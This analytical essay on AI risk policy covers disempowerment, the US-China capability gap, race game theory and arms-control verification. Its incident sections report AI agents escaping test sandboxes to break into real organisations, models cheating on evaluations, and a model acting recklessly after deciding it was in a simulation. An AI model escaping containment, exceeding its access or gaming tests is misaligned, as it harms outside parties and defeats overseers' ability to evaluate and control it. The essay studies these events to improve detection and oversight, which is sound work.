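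No event would mark the loss, because each step would look like a sensible decision to whoever took it. A company would let AI choose its suppliers because it chose better, and a ministry would have it draft regulations because it was faster. Nobody would have to intend the result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, much as in Christiano's second part. Even in this version, most of the damage would come before the event.

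This account may underestimate how much people would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. Tens of millions of unemployed voters might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, since a country or company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. That reply is stronger for companies in a competitive market than for a large democracy early in the process, when voters still have most of their power.

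The two views disagree most directly about whether human oversight pays. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict oversight to lose to companies without it. Both could be right at different times. Let $c$ be the cost of having a person check a decision, $e$ the chance that the check catches an error, and $L$ the company's loss from that error. Checking pays when

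$$eL>c.$$

If a check costs a company $5 and an error costs it $1,000, checking saves money when the AI is wrong 2% of the time but not when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. More reliable AI could therefore remove the commercial reason for oversight. The company would also leave harm to other people out of its estimate of what an error costs. Regulators can make the company pay for a crash, but they would struggle to put a price on a slight loss of public influence.

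### Why a treaty or a lead would not be enough

A treaty on frontier training wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because existing models could already replace many people. MIRI's draft treaty would leave those models in use, and under Plan A's cap, AI still takes over most labour. Such limits might delay disempowerment, but they wouldn't give companies or governments a new reason to need people.

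One state's lead wouldn't solve the problem either. A secure lead would reduce the pressure from foreign rivals to automate the state's army and administration. But its companies would still compete with each other, and its government would need its citizens less than before.

Kulveit and colleagues want international coordination, required human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent individual people's interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. An international agreement would have to cover how offices, courts and armies use AI, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a few large training runs. It would also require the intrusive government power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

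### What adoption and employment figures can reveal

Both views allow for a slow, fairly comfortable beginning, so early statistics can't easily show which is right. According to Thompson's summary, by May 2026 US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. But Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before AI can do every task, so rising wages today are only weak evidence against their view.

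The share of US firms that reported using AI in Census Bureau surveys rose steadily from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. The question stayed the same, so new wording can't explain the rise. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, the share would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. But new technologies rarely spread in a straight line, and the surveys count a firm that occasionally drafts emails with AI the same as one that has automated a department. A 2024 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

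Employment figures come closer to measuring lost influence, but their causes are harder to identify. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement. In September, Wu disagreed with their account of young workers. AI could cause such a gap, but so could a slump in technology hiring or higher interest rates, if they hurt young programmers more than young nurses. Comparing exposed and unexposed workers within the same company would rule out company-wide problems as the cause, but not a change in demand for one occupation.

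Unemployment figures arrive late. A company may stop hiring beginners months before the drop is clear in national data, and researchers may then argue for years about the cause. Some losses of influence would never appear in these figures, because a manager who approves whatever an AI recommends still counts as employed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments and researchers to track AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These measures could give earlier warning than unemployment figures, while workers still have jobs and can strike.

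## Whether one country can get far enough ahead to decide alone

The case for control by one state depends on that state having a long lead, and in 2026 most estimates put Chinese AI only four to nine months behind American AI. But a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI greatly sped up its own development, so the importance of a lead depends on the speed of progress as well as its length.

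### The measured lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. This is a rough stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better than it. The average gap was four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The gap grows to six months if the open model has to score higher than the model it is catching up with, not just come statistically close.

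Epoch AI also measures the gap on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and the average gap was 8 points. OpenAI's best score rose by about 9 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the four-month figure somewhat understates how far behind the followers are.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked only two months behind. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 96% for the best American model. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored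 44% against 78%.

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, intentionally or not, but they can't easily do this with private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month gap gives CAISI's eight months, though this may be a coincidence. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

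Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on 70 short tasks, but only matched a model nearly seven months old on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap in cyber capabilities may have stopped narrowing.

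News coverage of the lead is much more volatile than the measurements. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken one of Anthropic's leading models in a popular ranking. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that it was still well behind on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the best American models did so for about 20 of them.

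Newer figures give mixed evidence about the size of the US lead. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% (81.1 to 83.4) on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles. Nobody can convert that gap into months without knowing how hard the last few points are. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month lag, citing export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

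All these measures leave out models that companies haven't released. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If an American company kept its best model private for four months while Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of eight. Chinese companies might hold models back too. Public figures are least reliable when they matter most, because a project close to a decisive strategic advantage would have the strongest reasons for secrecy.

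Epoch AI estimates that training took about $6.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-5, a figure it calls speculative, and about $5.8\times10^{24}$ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 used roughly an eleventh of the computation, yet it came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Followers can evidently make up for a shortage of chips, partly by using methods that the leaders discovered. This may become harder if AI systems take over the research, because a country with more chips could then run more AI researchers.

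### What a few months are worth

Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every $T$ months. A country that is $L$ months ahead can then automate tasks that are

$$2^{L/T}$$

times as long. With a doubling every four months, a four-month lead is a factor of two and an eight-month lead is a factor of four. Either would be commercially valuable, but neither looks like enough to dominate a nuclear power.

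Suppose that AI-driven research makes progress ten times faster, and that the follower is still four months behind. Those four months contain forty months of progress at the old pace. If a doubling used to take four months, the leader is ahead by ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000.

This example assumes that the speed-up lasts and that the follower can't shorten the delay. If research ran ten times faster for only one month, the leader would gain ten months of progress at the old pace instead of forty. Theft could bring the follower closer, while a leader that stopped releasing models might pull further ahead. A system that can do tasks 1,000 times as long doesn't make its owner 1,000 times as powerful. Even with excellent designs, four months is a short time to build and deploy enough weapons to disarm another country.

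For the speed-up to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to produce further improvements that are at least as large. Let $r$ be the size of the next improvement relative to the last one. If $r$ is less than 1, a first improvement of size 1 eventually produces a total of

$$1+r+r^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

With $r=0.5$, the total gain grows to twice the original gain and the process then fades, unless people add more chips or new ideas. With $r$ at 1 or above, the process continues until something else runs short, such as data or time for experiments. AI can therefore be very useful to AI researchers without starting a runaway process.

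Nobody has yet shown that $r$ has reached 1. Amodei thinks AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that the central role of coding agents is arguably an early stage of this process. But AI can speed up development without the process becoming self-sustaining. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 13 points a year from then to GPT-5.5 Pro. Although the rate rose somewhat, companies were also spending much more on computing power, and a runaway process should make the rate keep climbing. The scores would reveal such a process late, though, because it would begin with models that only their developers could use.

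### When racing makes sense

Even a country that could win might be better off not racing. In a simple model, two evenly matched countries can each race or hold back. A country that wins alone gains $V$, and the other loses $V$. In a disaster, each loses 100. If both race, each is equally likely to win or lose, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If only one races, it can take more care, so the chance of disaster is lower.

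The payoffs to one of the countries are as follows:

| Game | $V$ | Chance of disaster if one races | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 30 | 5% | 0 | 25 | −35 | −20 |
| Chicken | 10 | 5% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −20 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 15% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each country whatever its rival does, so both race and end up at −20, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back is worthless here unless somebody can punish cheating.

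In a game of chicken, each country wants to race alone but would rather lose than have both race. Each therefore has a reason to commit to racing early and visibly, hoping the other will give way. If both commit, both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

In the stag hunt, a country races only because it fears its rival will race and leave it behind. Reliable information about the rival could therefore be enough to prevent a race, even without punishments.

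The two games with $V=10$ differ only in how dangerous a single racer is. People who think one careful leader could build superintelligence fairly safely will therefore tend to see a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. People who think the leader would probably lose control even without competition will see a stag hunt, or a game in which nobody should race.

### Models of a race

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in which each team chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits this model with first formalising the race to the bottom on AI safety.

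A version with two teams shows why the size of the lead matters. Let $s$ be the leader's level of care, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its system is safe. Let $\Delta$ be its lead, in units where full care costs one unit of speed. Each team gets 1 from winning safely, $1-e$ if the other team wins safely, and 0 from a disaster, so $e$ measures how hostile they are. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. It could instead overtake the leader by cutting its own care to just under $s-\Delta$, which is also what it could then expect to get. The follower stays back only if

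$$s(1-e)\ge s-\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility ($e=1$), the leader's level of care can be at most 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If hostility falls by half, the leader can double its care, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the lead is at least as large as $e$, the leader can be fully careful. Teams that are tied take no care at all.

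This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead leaves room for safety. But it also means that if a country takes a little less care in order to get slightly ahead of an equal rival, it may only make both sides more reckless. Better relations between them could improve safety as much as a longer lead.

Roussel and colleagues also conclude from the 2013 model that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. A team that knows its rival is just behind also knows how much care it has to give up to stay ahead. This is a problem for proposals, including MAIM, that need rivals to see into each other's projects. Inspections that confirm a rival is being careful should be much safer than inspections that only reveal who is ahead.

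Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, it treats the race as a trust dilemma, essentially the stag hunt, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a disaster is never worse for a team than complete defeat by a hostile rival, so a team facing certain defeat has nothing to lose.

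Roussel and colleagues drop this limit. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the country wins, and pausing carries none. $C$ is the harm from catastrophe, in units where a safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0, $C=2$ means that catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it.

Let $p$ be a country's chance of winning if both follow the same policy. With the values that Roussel and colleagues use for fairly well-informed enemies, their formulas imply that the country will pause alongside a pausing rival if

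$$C\ge5.18(1-p)-1,$$

and will pause even while its rival races if

$$C\ge19.7(1-p)-1.$$

The second condition is harder to meet because a country that pauses alone will probably lose, and its rival might still cause a catastrophe. Putting the two conditions together gives the following stable outcomes:

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
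|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $C$ below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | – | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | – | above 3.7 |

When the countries are evenly matched, catastrophe has to be nearly nine times as bad as victory is good before pausing is the only stable outcome. A strong leader is much more willing to pause because it expects to win anyway, but its follower is less willing, since cutting corners may be its only chance. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and catastrophe is moderately bad, the leader pauses and the follower keeps going. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that a leading country could pause alone and set an example.

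These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. If losing safely still brings 30% of the value of winning, level countries can sustain a mutual pause once $C$ passes 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also favors pausing, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubles, pausing becomes the only stable outcome for level countries when $C$ is about 2.2 instead of 8.9.

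The model probably makes a pause look too attractive. A country that "pauses" in the model runs no risk of catastrophe and can still win the race, so pausing is more like perfectly safe development than a halt. A real country that paused would have to give up the prize, at least for a while. The model's race also ends as soon as one country succeeds, and neither country can change its decision along the way. Roussel and colleagues say that adding more countries would probably make a stable pause less likely.

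They also argue that people increasingly see losing control as harmful, and cite opinion polls, new government safety institutes and warnings from researchers. That makes a moratorium more plausible, but much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, while the model's outcome depends on how the leaders who choose between racing and pausing see the danger. President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins implies that he values winning highly and has little fear of disaster.

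Rendall and colleagues make their case without a formal model. They name three risks of racing: the other country may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the resulting AI. They agree with Katzke and Futerman that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but they doubt that one is under way. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They add that China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls.

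If they are right, the situation now is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and American talk of a race could create one by convincing China that it has to compete. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, and a country can be in a dangerous race with a rival that is only trying to keep up commercially. Rendall and colleagues suggest that shared research on AI safety might work even if other agreements fail, because whoever finished first would be more likely to know how to keep the system under control.

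These analyses differ mostly on how bad a disaster would be compared with defeat, how likely a disaster is when only one country races, and whether the countries are already racing. None shows that a lead of a few months is safe. If the follower still has a real chance of winning with a lead that short, it has a reason to cut corners, and the leader has little time to be careful.

### How the best strategy depends on time and difficulty

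The choice between acting alone and acting together also depends on how soon transformative AI (systems that can do essentially any remote job) arrives and how hard it is to align. It helps to compare three strategies. Under *cooperative development*, national and international rules keep careful developers ahead, and those developers deploy safe systems widely to defend against unsafe ones. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies races for dominance. Under a *global moratorium*, states stop frontier development until they understand it better.

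| Time until transformative AI | Alignment fairly easy | Alignment moderately hard | Alignment very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with much stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

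Cooperation takes time because governments have to write rules, test them and persuade each other to comply. With enough time, it's the best choice even if alignment is very hard, because researchers can work on the problem while people benefit from weaker systems. It also concentrates less power than a national project and gives up fewer benefits than a halt.

Seeking a strategic advantage looks best when there is little time and alignment is easy enough for a hurried project to get it right. New technology often helps attackers before it helps defenders, because one attacker can use it immediately while a whole society has to adopt the defence. A dominant and responsible state might limit the damage until the defence is in place. If alignment is very hard, winning is worthless and only a moratorium helps. Extremely short timelines, of a year or two, also favour a moratorium even if alignment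 is easier, because governments would have no time to prepare for misuse or upheaval.

Forecasts don't settle which row applies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They note that the estimated dates have since moved earlier quickly, and that many people now expect it within a decade.

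The table assumes that all three strategies are possible and that nobody prefers one of them for other reasons. In practice a moratorium is probably the hardest to arrange, and cooperative development is the closest to what many governments already do. Strategic advantage requires a usable lead, and if making a system safe takes six extra months, the American lead is too short by the lower 2026 estimates.

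Because nobody knows which row or column is correct, it also matters how easily a government can change its policy. Governments can tighten cooperative rules gradually until they amount to a halt, and a country that has tried them can still switch to a national project. A race is much harder to reverse, because each side then has good reason to distrust the other. A moratorium can be followed by cooperation, but if chips keep improving while frontier research stops, developers will have far more computing power when the moratorium ends. Capabilities could then jump within months of the first new training runs.

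## Whether dangers become visible before they are irreversible

Governments that build institutions in steps need evidence to justify each step, and governments that wait for a crisis need one they can survive. Both routes work only if somebody notices the danger early enough. Let $D$ be the time between a harmful event and its discovery, $R$ the time people need to respond, and $T$ the time until the harm is irreversible. A warning helps only if

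$$D+R<T.$$

Nobody can measure $T$ for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but several incidents in 2026 give actual values for $D$. In each, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the developer's training or tests. None of the break-ins seems to have done lasting damage.

### Four break-ins

In June an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), but it found a way into the system behind a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and read internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

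In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were not supposed to have open internet access. Some gained access anyway, looked for material that would help them with the test, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI systems, had left a connection open, and the models broke into three real organisations. In another of Irregular's tests, Google's Gemini entered three companies by guessing a password or using credentials it found online.

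| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Up to 14 weeks |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, though it had already noticed the attack | 16 July (attack); 21 July (who was responsible) | 5 days; 10 days |
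| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | Google says it told them | By 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks |

The Hugging Face break-in was the first of these to become public, but the last to happen. Claude and Gemini had already broken into other organisations by then. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* notes that OpenAI's agents had also hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. Anyone who judged the danger in June from public information would have missed all of this.

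Incident databases can date incidents by when they were disclosed rather than when they happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is dated to Anthropic's announcement, although the earliest break-in was in April. A chart based on such dates would show a burst of incidents in late summer and few in spring.

### Where the time went

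News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Based on the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days and took another 29 to notify the government. It sent the notice to a mailbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it the next day, but the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

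Even after that investigation, the government had an incomplete account. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a ministerial briefing repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, in a public statement that IT-Online reproduces, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

A government employee's email of 18 September describes new disclosure targets at OpenAI. The company would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. These targets could shorten the 29 days of checking if OpenAI doesn't take too long to call an incident ready, but not the 54 days before it noticed anything.

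OpenAI saw warning signs well before the Hugging Face attack. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. The company took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

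When Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI learned on 20 July that it had accidentally caused the attack itself. It asked Hugging Face to help cancel stolen credentials that it had found in a separate investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

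So $D$ has to include the time people take to understand what they see. OpenAI's monitoring worked several times before anyone grasped how serious the problem was. Hugging Face also took longer to understand the attack because safety filters on leading AI models, meant to hinder attackers, blocked its analysis of the records, according to The Record. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* says that Hugging Face stopped the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

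### What the known incidents imply about unknown ones

A different party disclosed each of the four incidents. Hugging Face announced its own breach before it knew who was responsible, Anthropic announced the break-ins by Claude, Albanese revealed the Medicare breach, and The Wall Street Journal reported the incident involving Gemini.

Most of these discoveries followed from the first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that began for the same reason. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Irregular told Google about Gemini after learning of the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI's agents had breached a less watchful company, developers might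 have started looking much later.

Victims can't be relied on to notice. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not, and Services Australia appears to have learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. Suppose victims notice one breach in four, and that developers who search their records find a share $d$ of all breaches, independently of what victims notice. The share that nobody finds is then

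$$(1-0.25)(1-d).$$

If developers never search, 75% of breaches stay hidden. If they search and find 80% of those, 15% stay hidden. Four victims are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the sample leaves out victims who noticed a break-in but never learned that an AI system carried it out. The example still shows how much outsiders depend on developers choosing to search.

Developers also decide what to publish. Google knew about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks without announcing them. It told journalists it had not needed to, because the model had stopped by itself and done no damage. Another developer could apply the same standard and say nothing. Google's secret was hard to keep because Irregular and three outside companies also knew. An incident known only to a few employees would be much less likely to reach a newspaper.

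ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Meta had disclosed a similar case and that Anthropic reported a fourth incident after one of its researchers resigned over safety. All four developers are American. Outsiders can't tell whether other developers have had no incidents or haven't searched for any.

A long list of incidents can still overstate the number of separate failures. ETV Bharat links the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta to tests run by Irregular, so all three may come from one shared mistake. Irregular says it has fixed the problem.

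### Models and abilities that outsiders can't test

The public can't test a model it doesn't know about. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Another internal model entered the Medicare system, and one of the three Claude models was also internal.

Companies often run such models without the safeguards their products have, to measure what the model itself can do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If a product misbehaved once in 100,000 runs, an outsider who tried it 1,000 times would probably see nothing, but the same model inside the company might misbehave about once in 1,000 runs.

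Testing is itself dangerous, because developers need realistic tests with the safeguards off to learn how dangerous a model is. The 2026 break-ins all happened during testing or training. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, which prevented further break-ins but also meant that nobody was using those evaluations to measure the models' hacking ability.

Some tests also lack tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". If one model could manage 16-hour tasks and another 64-hour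 tasks, METR couldn't reliably tell them apart. If task length doubles every four months, METR could miss eight months of progress, which is about as long as the larger estimates of the American lead over China.

Cheating makes a model's test scores harder to interpret. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks as intended, passes another 25 by cheating, and fails the rest scores 65% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 53% if the testers discard those 25 tasks. An employer who wants honest work should probably prefer the 40% figure, but someone worried about danger should care a great deal about the 25 tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't solving the exercise as OpenAI intended, but they showed more hacking ability than it required.

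A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it thinks a situation is real. One Claude model reasoned that an action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. In that case, suspecting a simulation made the model more reckless. A model that became more careful when it suspected a test would be a worse problem for testers, because they would see safer behaviour than the model shows in real use.

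### What outsiders can see

Outsiders do get some information, though, from the system cards that developers publish, which describe a model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for example, included two tests of the model's ability to find new software flaws. But developers usually write these cards for models they are releasing, and they can't include incidents they haven't noticed.

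Government institutes give a more independent view. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI could test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's help because anyone could download it. But they need a developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, so they are much better at measuring followers than at measuring a leader that wants secrecy.

METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had more access. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that they were assessing the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and their findings came out on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says its agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the scoring worked. Without outside reviewers, the public would have had only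 OpenAI's explanation. But the review began after the attack, and it happened because OpenAI had agreed to it.

Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators in the company, and OpenAI has pledged to do the same. These evaluators could help earlier. Someone with an employee's access might have seen OpenAI's warning signs in May and June and would have had less reason to let the tests continue. Access alone wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI's own leaders had it and missed the importance of the agents' messages. Evaluators would also have a great deal to read. The review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs, and a filter that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms for every billion.

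### Timely warnings or late detection

The incidents were arguably warnings that came in time. The agents were seeking test answers or statistics and did little damage, and developers found most of the breaches soon after they started looking. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents within a day of starting its review, so much of the delay came from not searching, which is easy to correct. Its newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases. The pauses and voluntary accords that followed also suggest that companies and governments took notice.

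A less reassuring reading is that detection took months even under easy conditions. The evidence was in the developers' own records, and in Anthropic's case the models had written out much of their reasoning. Investigators did not have to overcome efforts by a company or an AI system to hide a breach. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 during a three-month delay like the one in the Medicare case. If AI-driven research made progress ten times faster, it would grow by a factor of about 180 over the same period.

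Both readings fit what has happened so far. The incidents are good evidence that careless break-ins can come to light while still minor. They are much weaker evidence about a system that conceals its actions, and almost no evidence about slow losses of influence, which may never produce an incident.

Future incidents could show which of the two readings is right, provided that developers publish both the date of each incident and the date it was discovered. If the hopeful reading is right, the gap between those dates will shrink from months to days even as companies run more agents, developers or victims will find most breaches before journalists do, and any serious incident will follow milder ones of the same kind. Detection is falling behind if reviews keep finding breaches from many months earlier, if the public keeps learning of breaches through leaks and resignations, or if a severe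 incident occurs without a milder one of the same kind before it.

A fall in reported incidents could mean safer models or worse detection. Outside evaluators could find out which by secretly adding harmless, simulated breaches to a developer's records. If the developer found 15 of 20 simulated breaches and also reported six real ones, the true total would be around eight, as long as the real ones were about as easy to find.

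## Whether a secret breach of an agreement can be detected in time

An agreement to limit AI lasts only if each party can discover cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Inspectors who could go anywhere and examine everything would probably discover cheating, but few governments would give them that access.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who check for cheating also learn things that would help their own side in a war. They think this reluctance explains much of the history of arms races. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong at lower cost. The usual explanation for why they rarely make one is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state can remove its rival's fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

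### What inspectors must and must not learn

In their model, one state might arm secretly while another monitors it. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and $\tau$ the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. Let $S$ be the reward for compliance, which the cheater loses once the other side finds out. Let $G$ be the gain from the new weapons and $k$ the cost of building them. Leaving out the discount for waiting, the state will comply if

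$$S\,[\lambda+(1-\lambda)\tau]\ge \lambda G-k.$$

With $S=4$, $G=20$ and $k=0.2$, a state with a 10% chance of success complies if the monitor has at least a 39% chance of catching it. If its chance of success doubles to 20%, the monitor needs a 94% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show why a technology that lets cheaters succeed quickly needs much more intrusive monitoring.

An agreement also has a maximum level of monitoring, above which the monitoring state would do better to attack or rearm with what it has learned than to keep the deal. If the minimum needed to detect cheating in time is higher than this maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

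Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. They never agreed on limits for aircraft. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors on the ground could have checked compliance, and Britain didn't want inspectors to find out how small its military stocks were.

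Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that hid the programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had good reason to fear inspectors even with nothing to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

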